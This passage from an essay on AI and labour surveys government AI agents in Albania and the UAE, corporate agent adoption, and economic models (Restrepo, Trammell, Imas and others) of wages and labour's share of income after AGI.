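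Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, which is meant to join Diella in handling a range of procurement processes. He promised that companies that lose a tender will be able to check every page of the process by hand (Albeu, *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). If he keeps that promise, the public could finally see some evidence of what the systems contribute to a decision. An actor, Anila Bisha, is suing the government, alleging that it used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without her consent (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government denies misusing her likeness.

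### Government by agents in the UAE

In April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates said it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The plan includes "autonomous execution and decision-making", and ministers' performance reviews will take into account how quickly they make the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. In May the cabinet approved a first list of services and a program to train 80,000 federal employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The first agents work on procurement, tax auditing, technical support and "customer happiness".

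A full strategy followed on November 25. According to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, the strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half. It also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90 percent, a figure that means little without a starting point or a definition of accuracy. The report describes the main goal as moving half of government operations to models "supported by" AI agents. This is looser than April's wording, though the difference may only be a matter of translation. A service in which an AI prepares the file and an official decides would meet the November target but would hardly count as autonomous.

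WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for public services, has 3.8 million users and processes 95 percent of requests using AI. It renews certain licenses and medical appointments before the customer asks. In the emirate of Ajman, an assistant warns business owners when their trade license is about to expire. If the lease on their premises needs renewing first, it arranges this with the municipality and then renews the license. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services "autonomous" in under 90 days, though 13 of the 16 depend on the same system for reconciling payments.

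Ajman's assistant coordinates two offices and a business owner, so the owner doesn't have to deal with each office separately. This is about the easiest kind of coordination, because deciding whether a license qualifies for renewal is mostly a matter of checking documents against rules, and no one has to weigh one person's claim against another's. The numbers come from the government's own news agency and mostly count users and services. Judging the quality of the decisions would take figures on how many people the systems wrongly turned down and how often an official had to correct a decision.

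Omar Al Olama, the UAE minister responsible for AI, said that officials had mapped every government service and found that about 70 percent could tolerate some use of AI. They weren't considering AI for the other 30 percent because the risk of a mistake was too high. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he says that every federal AI agent must connect to a central "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that both people and AI systems audit the logs. He compared the permissions for agents to those in a bank, where one employee prepares a transaction and another has to approve it. He also said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

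Al Olama also drew what he called a red line at decisions that affect a person's livelihood. The line is sensible but hard to keep to. The government plans to launch an assistant called Mira in March 2027. It will focus at first on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A foreign worker whose permit lapses can lose the job that depends on it. Mira may only fill in the application and leave the decision to an official, which would respect the red line on paper. But the worker could still lose the job if Mira entered the wrong date, or if a tax agent wrongly flagged the employer for an audit.

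Reviews of ministers' performance create the opposite incentive. A minister who wants to look fast has a reason to classify a doubtful service as low-risk, and converted services are much easier to count than the harm from a bad decision. Christiano described this preference for measurable goals, and here it affects how much authority people give to AI in the first place.

In the long run, the most important use of AI in government could be summarizing proposals for the people who decide on them. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's top executive body, first used an AI meeting platform that analyzes proposals beforehand and writes summaries for the members. The human members keep all the council's powers, but a busy member may read only the summary, in which case what the AI leaves out affects the vote. How much power the platform has therefore depends on how often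 members read the full proposals. Diella, by contrast, has a title but, so far, little visible power.

### Agents inside large companies

A great deal of coordination happens inside companies, where outsiders can't observe it, so the evidence is mostly self-reported. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

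The profit figure may be flat because companies need time to reorganize around the agents, as factories did with electric motors. Competition may also be passing the savings on to customers, or there may not be much to save yet. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that agents manage 40 percent of these companies, since a firm can use agents widely to draft emails without having them direct anyone.

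Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to control. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic says that no part of what it measured is fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an outside check would be useful. Even if the figure is somewhat inflated, a rise that steep in six months probably reflects a real change in how the company works. The change may not carry over to other businesses soon, because Anthropic's staff know the models unusually well and much of their work is in software. The figure also covers only research and development, which is a narrower job than the one Andon Labs gave Luna, which included hiring the staff and spending the budget.

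## Economic models of a world where machines can do all work

The AI managers in San Francisco and Stockholm still needed people to make coffee and catch their mistakes. Economists have modeled economies in which machines need no such help, to work out whether people would still find jobs and what those jobs would pay. In nearly all these models, labor's share of income falls toward zero. Wages rise without limit in some models and fall to zero in others.

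### What comparative advantage guarantees

In the earlier example, more got done if a person appraised houses, even though an AI was ten times as fast at it. The example left out her pay. An hour of the AI's time produces as many appraisals as ten hours of hers, so nobody will pay her more per hour than a tenth of what the AI costs. If the AI costs $300 an hour, she can earn up to $30. If it costs $5, she can earn at most 50 cents, even though her comparative advantage is the same.

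Comparative advantage shows that some task is worth giving to a human worker, but not that the worker could live on the wage. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the same point and adds that anyone willing to work for next to nothing can always find a job.

Trammell argues that if a robot could do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that electricity would be worth a lot, so the owners of power plants might be able to charge a lot for it. Many people instead assume that machine time would cost almost nothing, so no one would pay a human a decent wage for the same work. Economists have to model the whole economy to find out what machine time would cost.

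### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy where either people or compute can do any kind of work. Compute here includes computing power plus the energy and machinery that physical jobs need. Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to replicate an hour of any human work with a finite amount of compute, however large. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

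He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing unless it gets more and more of that work or pays an ever higher price for it. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, logistics, policing and decision making. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, such as hospitality, the arts, customer support and judging court cases. He therefore counts much of coordination as bottleneck work, but not the job of a judge.

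Restrepo's main result is that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This is consistent with comparative advantage, though it may seem to contradict it. In the example from his slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, machines have a comparative advantage in making bread and people in making wine. If each made only that good, bread would become ever more plentiful as compute grew, while the supply of wine would stay fixed because the workforce doesn't grow. Wine would eventually become so valuable relative to bread that machines would start making it too. In trade theory, a large enough trading partner likewise produces both goods, and its costs determine their relative price.

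Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, the contributions of people and compute simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, then

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the machines' compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from each unit of compute. If it would take five units of compute to replicate an appraiser's work, she frees those five units for other uses and earns 5A. Before AGI, the economy needed people and computers together, so more computers made each worker more valuable. After AGI, another data center adds to output without raising her wage.

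Suppose that all human work equals 1 unit of compute and that A is 1. When machines supply 1 unit, output is 2 and workers receive 50 percent of it. When machines supply 9 units, output is 10 and the workers' share is 10 percent. At 99 units, output is 100 and their share is 1 percent. Workers earn 1 in all three cases, although output is fifty times larger in the third case than in the first.

Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. His lowest figure for a human brain is 10¹⁵. At that figure, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all today's machines, so on these figures computing capacity would have to grow greatly before the labor share becomes tiny. The comparison is rough, because an AI may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

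The fixed wage also depends on fixed technology. In an extension of the model, AI does scientific research, which makes both machines and people more productive. The equation for this version implies that wages keep rising, but output rises faster, so the labor share still goes to zero.

### Jobs that machines might never take

Restrepo finds that machines may never take over many of today's jobs. An AI might be able to run a hotel's front desk, but the compute it used would not be available for fusion research or for defending the planet against asteroids. If the economy can grow without more receptionists, their work may never become valuable enough to justify using compute on it. People would then keep the job because they do it more cheaply. This also limits their pay, since hotels would switch to machines if receptionists cost more than the compute that could replace them.

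Such jobs would be stable but give workers little leverage. Restrepo chose his title because the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas after AGI the effect would be barely noticeable. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over institutions when the economy no longer depends on their work, and in Restrepo's model that condition holds even for people who still have jobs.

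Restrepo also argues that total wages could not fall below their level before AI. A group of workers making up 1 percent of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, could move to a zone without AI and produce what 1 percent of workers produced in the old economy. If they were adding less than that to the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must be adding at least that much, and their wages equal what they add.

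The argument applies to workers as a group, but an individual may still lose. Suppose an interpreter earns a high wage because machines can't yet interpret well. When they can, her wage drops to the cost of the compute that would replace her. If a shortage of compute delays automation, wages adjust gradually as firms build more data centers. If automation is delayed because nobody yet knows how to do it, a breakthrough can cut her pay almost overnight, while people whose work still can't be automated may earn large temporary premiums.

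In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think the benefit to workers is much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, so his result leaves room for wages to fall from their present level. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

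Thompson and colleagues also question whether doubling compute and labor would double what people get out of the economy, as the model assumes. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit production. When people's incomes double, they don't buy twice as much of everything, but tend to shift their spending toward things like health care and education. Some people also want work itself, as a chance to create or learn. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, because spectators partly value human struggle. But they concede that this matters little for growth, which requires only enough automatable tasks to keep output rising.

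Their objection about compute is more damaging to any forecast based on the model. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, although the specialized chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If chips and algorithms stopped getting more efficient, more compute would require proportionally more money. Growth might then stop at 9 units in the example above, leaving workers with 10 percent of income indefinitely.

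Adoption could also be slow. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that human labor would remain cost-effective for decades in visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The estimate can hardly hold for all such tasks, since twenty years of halving would make automation about a million times cheaper.

### Why the models disagree about wages

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how perfectly machines replace people and whether anything besides labor and machines is scarce. The table shows wages under three of Trammell's example equations, with human work fixed at 1 unit. The wage in each row is scaled to equal 100 when machines supply 1 unit.

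| Assumption | Wage with 1 unit of machine work | Wage with 9 units | Wage with 99 units | Labor share with 99 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people perfectly and nothing else is scarce | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Machines can do everything but still make people somewhat more productive | 100 | 200 | 547 | 9% |
| Machines replace people perfectly but natural resources are fixed | 100 | 45 | 14 | 0.5% |

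The top row is the simplest version of Restrepo's result. In the middle row, wages rise more than fivefold even though the labor share falls. *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) finds that wages can even grow without limit as the labor share goes to zero. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that, for a given amount of capital per worker, wages peak at some labor share, and any automation that pushes the share below that point makes workers poorer.

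In the bottom row, people and robots crowd onto the same land. Epoch AI compares this with farming before the Industrial Revolution, when a growing population shared scarce fields and wages sank to subsistence. Wages stopped falling at that point because hunger limited the supply of workers. With AIs they could fall further, because hunger would not limit the supply of AIs, whose upkeep might cost less than a person's food.

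Better technology could offset the crowding for a long time, and the article's author thinks wages could plausibly rise for many years after AGI. He doubts that technology can improve forever, because productivity growth of even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125. The physical limits he describes are a reason to expect wages to fall eventually, but they don't show that the fall would come within a century.

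Trammell thinks crowding is a weak force for now, because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would reassure a farmer who owns her fields, but a tenant's wage could still fall while her rent rose.

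In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), cheaper automated goods raise rents on a fixed resource only if people's total spending on those goods falls. If the price of clothes halves and people buy only a few more, they use the money left over to bid up the price of houses near the beach. If they buy three times as many clothes, they spend more on clothes than before, and the price of beach houses doesn't go up.

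*A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017) gives another reason wages can collapse. Every good in this model requires two tasks. "Traditional" capital, such as a truck, always does one of them. Either a worker or "advanced" capital, such as software that can drive the truck, does the other. More trucks make driving more valuable, but this may raise the return on the software instead of drivers' wages. As advanced capital improves, workers retreat to the most complex tasks, where their comparative advantage is greatest. If 60 percent of all spending pays for tasks that either workers or advanced capital could do, workers earn 30 percent of total income when they hold half of these tasks and 6 percent when they hold a tenth.

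Wages could still rise if workers received a smaller share of a growing economy. But when Susskind lets advanced capital accumulate over time, wages fall steadily to zero, even though workers keep a comparative advantage in the work that remains. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the value of a unit of compute levels off above zero, which puts a floor under wages.

Investment decisions can also lower wages. Trammell describes an economy in which capital can go into either fully automated production or tools for people. If automated production improves much faster than the tools, investors move their money into automation. A carpenter's wage then falls because hardly anyone finds it worthwhile to supply her with good equipment.

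*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on labor income. Automation shrinks the set of tasks that need people, while better technology can make people more productive in the remaining tasks. Labor income survives full automation only if productivity rises fast enough to offset the loss of tasks.

One way to preserve a large labor share is to assume that machines can't do some essential task at all. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement are much harder for computers than for people. If some essential physical task remains impossible to automate, the labor share settles at a positive level, which is half in the paper's example. If automating the task is possible but takes a very large amount of compute, the share still goes to zero once there is enough compute.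 Strict impossibility is hard to defend, since human bodies already do this work on a modest amount of energy.

### Is checking the machines' work the last human job?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that people would be missed. They argue that human verification, meaning checking what machines have done and taking responsibility for it, would limit growth once machines did everything else. More compute makes it cheaper to have an AI do a task, but checking the result takes human time and sometimes a long wait. A person can judge a picture in seconds, but the flaws in a corporate strategy may take years to appear. Companies would therefore have people decide what they want, machines produce it and people check the result.

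Suppose a bank's staff can check 1,000 loans a day. If its AI goes from making 1,000 loans a day to making 100,000, the share checked by a person falls from 100 percent to 1 percent. The bank can limit the AI's lending or let most loans through unchecked, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to favor letting them through. If somebody else bears the losses from bad loans, the bank has little reason to hire more checkers, even if they are badly needed. The number of these jobs therefore depends heavily on who is legally liable.

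Better machines could also replace human checkers, because AGI as Restrepo defines it could do that work. Catalini and colleagues answer that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, so both could miss the same mistake. This problem is serious if the two are copies of one model, but less so if they differ in design and training. Human inspectors share blind spots as well. Some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check even for someone who doesn't understand how the machine found them.

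The supply of people who can check AI's work well might shrink too. Junior staff learn judgment by doing routine work, which AI would take over, and experts who correct an AI produce data that can train their replacement. Catalini and colleagues call the extra pay for work that is hard to measure "precarious", because it disappears once someone finds a way to measure the work.

Taking responsibility is a more secure role for humans than checking, because the law can require a person to answer for a decision however capable the machines are. Albania's Constitutional Court left responsibility for Diella's actions with the official who holds the legal power. But one official can answer for a million decisions, and an insurer mainly needs enough money to pay claims. Catalini and colleagues expect this business to concentrate in a few firms with large balance sheets. Most of the income might then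 go to the firms' owners rather than to a large workforce.

People would still have to tell the machines what they want. A couple can best judge whether a house suits them, for example, but they would be judging for their own benefit, and it is not obvious that anyone would pay them for it.

### What the models can establish

Models like these can show which premises an argument leaves out. The claim that wages will fall because robots will be cheaper also requires something like fixed land or investors who stop buying tools for people. The claim that people will be fine because they will always be relatively good at something requires a reason why machine time would stay valuable. The models are less useful for predicting how high wages would be. In one calculation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages stagnate at a low level, but Trammell objects that equally reasonable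 parameters would give a different answer.

Predicted dates are even less reliable. In Bara's worked example, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. He assumes compute grows about 22 percent a year, and he compares the whole world's compute with the work of only half a million people. Doubling the growth rate would cut the 92 years to 46, while using a realistic workforce would delay the date by decades.

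The models also rest on assumptions about people's tastes. Restrepo supposes that enough compute could make up for the lack of a therapist's human touch, for example by providing a superhuman team at any hour. He may be right about many patients, but his equations can't show what they would choose. The equations also don't include a government. He assumes that workers receive the value of what they add, which in practice requires contracts that someone enforces. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change how income is divided, and workers might then not receive even the wage that the model predicts.

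## Whether demand for human-made goods and services would keep people employed

If many therapy patients would insist on a human therapist whatever machines offered, Restrepo's model leaves out customers who will pay for a person, and their demand could keep people employed. The usual example is a concert by human players. Trammell, in his essay for Forethought, calls this a "human-intrinsic good" because it includes a human by definition. A concert by robots would be a different kind of concert, even if they played just as well.

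According to the LessWrong post *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed*, Anton Korinek and a co-author, Juelfs, use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that exist because people want a human to do them. They expect these to be the only jobs left once other human labor is worth less than a worker needs to live on. Whether these jobs could employ a whole society depends on how many goods and services people want from a human, and how much they would give up to get them.

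### Why a customer might insist on a person

Susskind divides the preference for human work into aesthetic, achievement and empathy reasons. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. Spectators like to see people push against human limits, so a race between robots would probably interest them less than one between sprinters, and human chess has thrived although computers play it better. On empathy, Susskind thinks machines already recognize emotions well, sometimes better than people, but that only a conscious machine could share them. Someone who is dying, for example, may want a companion who shares their feelings.

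These reasons protect fewer jobs than they seem to. Plenty of shoppers use the automated checkout and plenty of taxpayers use software, because they want groceries or a finished tax return, although professionals often say that clients value the personal touch. Susskind also doubts that many people would choose a human regardless of the difference in quality. A patient who prefers a human doctor may well change her mind if the machine misses half as many tumors. Tastes could even shift in favor of machines. Susskind imagines listeners who value a piece of music because an AI wrote it, drawing on more human experience than any composer could have.

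### The relational sector

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), makes the most developed case that demand alone would preserve human work. He expects jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of its value. This sector includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, tailors, guides and Starbucks baristas, whom the company has gone back to hiring in greater numbers after trying to automate.

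Imas starts his argument with farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs fewer than 2 percent. People can eat only so much, so food took up a smaller share of Americans' income as they got richer, and workers moved into factories and then into services. He thinks AI would cause the same shift away from commodities in general, by which he means products that people value without caring who made them.

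Suppose a family has an income of 100 and spends 60 on commodities and 40 on services such as restaurants and childcare. If the price of commodities halves, the same commodities cost 30. If the family spends 24 of the 30 it saves on more services, their share of its budget rises from 40 to 64 percent. Part of this shift is a price effect, because commodities are cheaper compared with services. The rest is an income effect, because the family can afford more of everything and chooses to add mostly services. Economists measure the income effect by income elasticity, which is how fast spending on something grows relative to income. If the elasticity is above one, that spending takes up a growing share of the budget as income rises.

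In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2015) found that income effects accounted for most of the movement of workers between agriculture, manufacturing and services during past economic growth. They used data on 39 countries since the Second World War and household surveys from the United States and India. A 2019 revision estimates the share at over 75 percent, and a 2020 revision puts it at over 73 percent for changes within countries. Both percentages are shares of the movement predicted by their model, which fits the broad pattern but not every detail. Timo Boppart used a different model and found that income and price effects mattered about equally.

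Imas's argument depends on a strong income effect because that effect would work even if AI automated every sector at the same rate. The effect also has to last, and Comin and colleagues also find that the shift in demand toward services doesn't level off as households get richer. But their data cover ordinary differences in income, and Imas applies the result to a society that may be far richer than any in their sample.

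Imas argues that this demand would last because many wants are comparative. Once people have enough food and clothing, they increasingly want things because other people want them and can't have them. In experiments by Imas and his colleagues, people offered more for a product when others would have to go without it, and exclusivity added less to the value of art made with AI. Producing more goods can't satisfy this desire, because other people get more goods too. Imas argues that human work can supply some exclusivity because a tailor has only so many hours, whereas people assume that a machine could always make another copy.

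The relational sector would also tend to become more expensive because of Baumol's cost disease. Where productivity hardly grows, prices rise relative to everything else because pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but the barber expects a modern wage. In Imas's future, these rising prices, which people usually complain about, would be good news for workers, because the money customers spend on human services is somebody's income.

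Imas claims that spending and jobs will shift toward relational work and that this will keep labor a substantial part of the economy, although he thinks the labor share may well shrink. He is mainly talking about rich countries. Countries that depend on making commodities for rich ones might lose their customers and lack the incomes to support a large relational sector of their own.

The historical evidence for a shift in spending toward services is much stronger than the evidence for a shift toward services that people value because a human provides them. Comin and colleagues' main estimates divide all spending into agriculture, manufacturing and services, so a bank transfer counts as a service just as a massage does. Imas points out that his more relational categories, such as education, care and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. But parents who need childcare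 while they work currently have to hire a person, so we can't tell from their spending whether they care that the babysitter is human or only want their child kept safe.

The same difficulty affects Struck and Velic's *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (2019). They argue that workers have kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation because demand has moved toward ever more sophisticated goods. This shift would help workers after AGI only if producing those goods still required human workers, or if customers wanted them involved anyway.

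### How a mild taste for human work could be enough

Trammell doubts that human-intrinsic goods will save the labor share, but he also gives the clearest demonstration that they could. He imagines people whose satisfaction, u, depends on the machine-made goods they have, K, and the human work they enjoy, L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where e is about 2.72. However many machine-made goods these people get, their satisfaction from them never quite reaches 10. Satisfaction from human work never reaches 1. They could live very well without any human work at all, so this is a mild taste.

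Let L stay at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow with the number of machines. Prices will settle in proportion to the extra satisfaction that one more unit brings, since otherwise people would gain by buying less of one thing and more of the other. One more unit of human work always adds satisfaction at a rate of e^(−1), about 0.37, while the rate for machine-made goods is 10e^(−K), which shrinks quickly as K grows.

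| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Price of a unit of human work, in machine-made goods | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

When K is 10, one more machine-made good is almost worthless to people, and they would give up 810 machine-made goods for one more unit of human work. Human work takes nearly all the spending because machine-made goods have become so plentiful, not because it has become more enjoyable. When the supply of a good doubles, people spend less on it in total if its price falls by more than half. That must eventually happen if there is a limit to how much satisfaction that kind of good can give, so the limit matters more than the exact equation.

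In this example, human work is also a luxury. When K averages 5, a person with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work. Someone with the average budget spends 52 percent of it on human work, and someone with ten times as much spends about 81 percent. Making everyone richer would therefore raise the labor share even if machine-made goods did not become more plentiful relative to human work.

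Most economic models of automation can't produce these results, according to Trammell, because they make two simplifications. They usually combine everything into a single "output" that people can either consume or turn into new machines at a fixed rate. Labor can then keep a high share of income only if it is needed to make machines as well as to satisfy consumers, and hardly anyone cares whether humans make the machines. The models also tend to assume that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are, which rules out luxuries. Without those assumptions, machines that build more machines may even help workers, because they make other goods abundant and human work more valuable by comparison.

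Even a labor share of 99 percent wouldn't guarantee most people a decent living. One singer can perform for a stadium, or for millions of viewers at home, and Trammell notes that the labor share could stay high because of a few top entertainers while everyone else's wages shrank as a fraction of GDP. Imas's examples of nurses and teachers are more reassuring, since a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time and more demand for care therefore requires more nurses.

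### Other things that would stay scarce

In Trammell's example, human work is the only thing that doesn't become plentiful. In reality, he argues, it would compete with many other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, minerals, and products that a single company controls through a patent. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of US GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 percent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent. If scarcity can turn a tiny sector into most of the economy, it is not obvious why that sector would be the arts rather than mining.

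People also buy some things to beat a rival. When two armies both double their weapons, neither is safer, and each still wants more. Whether this kind of spending grows as a share of the economy depends on the contest. If lawyers on both sides of a case have found every good argument, more legal work stops changing the verdict, and legal spending's share of the economy falls. If the larger army nearly always wins, military spending could keep growing indefinitely, but machines would supply the weapons.

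Some people may also never tire of certain machine-made goods. Trammell mentions extra years of life and, more strangely, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness in the world as possible and can pay to create happy artificial minds. She would value the billionth mind as much as the first. If she kept accumulating capital, her spending alone could in principle drive labor's share of the whole economy toward zero. This scenario is far-fetched, but it illustrates a weakness in predictions about the very long run, since the behavior of typical consumers may not matter much if a few unusual ones end up with most of the money.

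### The hours in a day

Human services also take time to enjoy, and machines would compete for that time. Most people would pay to avoid a dull film, even one they would mildly enjoy, because they have better things to do with the evening. Trammell puts this into a second equation:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L.

L is the fraction of her time that a person spends with human performers, and N is the quality of what machines offer her the rest of the time. When machine-made goods are plentiful, an hour with them is worth about N, while an hour with the performers is worth 1. She therefore spends all her time with the performers if N is 0.8, but none if N is 1.2, even if the tickets are free. Real people like variety and would switch less abruptly, but a lower ticket price wouldn't attract anyone who would rather spend the evening elsewhere.

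Appetite and physical stamina have similar limits. Eating a human cook's dinner leaves a diner less hungry for a better meal, and a handmade chair takes up room in the house. Trammell cites an argument by Yanagimoto (2026) that a similar effect may already help explain falling birth rates. According to this argument, raising a child is about as enjoyable as it ever was, while other ways to spend those years have kept improving, so subsidies for parents make little difference.

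The argument about time is strongest for entertainment and weaker where a person's work accompanies something the customer would be doing anyway. A human waiter adds company to a meal without making it longer, so the diner only has to prefer him to a robot waiter, not to everything else she could do that night. Much of Imas's relational sector is like this. The diner might still choose a robot that was better at the job, but only if it were better by enough to outweigh her liking for a person.

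### New products

Trammell's strongest objection is to the assumption that demand for goods has a ceiling. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notice that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, while a song will always need a singer. They predict that nearly all spending will eventually go to songs. A thousand years later, almost none of it goes to songs, because people invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, and someone who wants a smartphone won't accept horses instead, however many are offered.

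New inventions raise the ceiling on how much satisfaction machine-made goods can give people. To include this, the machine-made goods term in the first equation can become N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N is the ceiling. If N stays at 10, this is the earlier example with machine-made goods counted in units a tenth the size. If N instead grows so that it always equals K, one more machine-made good always adds satisfaction at a rate of e^(−1). One more unit of human work adds the same amount, so the two have the same price. People buy K units of machine-made goods and one unit of human work, so labor's share is 1/(K + 1).

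| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labor's share if the ceiling stays at 10 | Labor's share if the ceiling grows in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

With the same mild taste for human work, labor can therefore receive almost everything or almost nothing, depending on how fast people and machines invent things worth having. For labor to receive almost nothing, invention has to nearly keep up with production. If the ceiling grew only with the square root of K, it would be at 10 when K was 100, and labor would again receive 99 percent. Trammell expects the ceiling to keep up for an extremely long time, because it has done so in the past and intelligent machines could work on new products. If good ideas got harder to find, he thinks spending would move toward research, but machines would do that work.

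In the right-hand column, wages don't have to fall. A unit of human work buys one machine-made good at every stage, and the goods keep improving. The singer therefore lives better than before, even though her pay becomes a tiny share of the economy.

Trammell gives the US soda market as an example. No other company can sell the original Coke, and Americans buy far more soda than they used to, yet Coke's share of sales has fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today. Competitors came up with enough other drinks people liked that they didn't have to copy Coke. He suspects that being human will work the same way, since nobody can duplicate it but many other pleasures can compete with it.

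Trammell concludes that a preference for human work will probably slow the fall in labor's share of income without reversing it. People may be more attached to other people than to a soft drink, and he concedes that even a quintillion-dollar effort might not produce entertainment that audiences prefer to Lionel Messi. But people would have to keep preferring human work to anything that might be invented, across enough of the economy to matter, and they have rarely been that loyal to a product.

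### What Imas and Trammell disagree about

Both economists rely on Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023), which examines American household spending on 362 kinds of goods and services. Hubmer found that, at any given time, richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on things that take a lot of labor to supply. The price of machinery also fell relative to consumer goods. Both of these help workers in Trammell's first example, but labor's overall share in the United States fell as the country grew richer. Hubmer attributes this to new technology that kept creating uses for capital, which outweighed the benefit to labor from people's tastes.

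Trammell takes this as a small preview of what advanced AI would do, while Imas takes it as evidence that jobs can move toward labor-intensive services even as labor's total share falls. Hubmer's finding fits both readings, though it shows that the tastes of the rich have not been enough to keep the labor share from falling, at least in recent decades.

Imas wrote in his essay that he and Trammell were asking different questions. Trammell was asking what happens to labor's share in the limit, as machines and their products multiply, while Imas was asking where spending and jobs would go in rich countries as commodities got cheap. Trammell objected in the comments that advanced AI would also speed up the invention of new products, and that one couldn't tell what would happen to labor overall without accounting for this.

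He objected in particular to Imas's use of billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food, as a guide to what everyone might buy later. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages. People are hundreds of times richer now than they were then, but they still spend close to nothing on human performers. The spending of someone with forty times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now.

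Imas replied that the medieval rich had no mass-produced alternatives, whereas today's rich can buy machine-made versions of almost anything and still choose to pay for human work. He also thought performers were the wrong group to count. Teaching, nursing and hospitality already include human contact that customers value, and he expected that contact to become the main thing they paid for as machines took over the rest of the job. Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, the relational share may have risen and could keep rising. Imas admitted he had overstated the difference between their two questions.

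Imas is right that today's billionaires have better alternatives than a medieval lord did, but they can only turn down machine-made goods that already exist. No billionaire has yet been able to choose a human teacher over a machine that is better in every way except that it isn't human. The more important dispute is therefore over the size of the relational sector, which depends on why people hire teachers and nurses today.

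Imas's topic is more relevant to employment, because even a small labor share could support a lot of well-paid work in a much larger economy. Trammell's question matters more for who would own and have power over the future. They contradict each other on one point, whether the labor share would eventually approach zero. Imas says demand for relational work would prevent this. But as Trammell pointed out, the formal model behind Imas's essay doesn't include new products, so it can't rule out the decline that Trammell expects them to cause.

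### Hiring people for status

Another argument for human work starts from people's wish to rank above their neighbors. In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine that everyone has a machine that can make any good, and most services, at no cost. Nobody could show off with designer sneakers, because anyone could have the same pair. Alfano and Maffettone think people who cared about status would instead seek something still scarce, which is other people's time. They would want a handmade coat, for example, because someone had spent a month making it.

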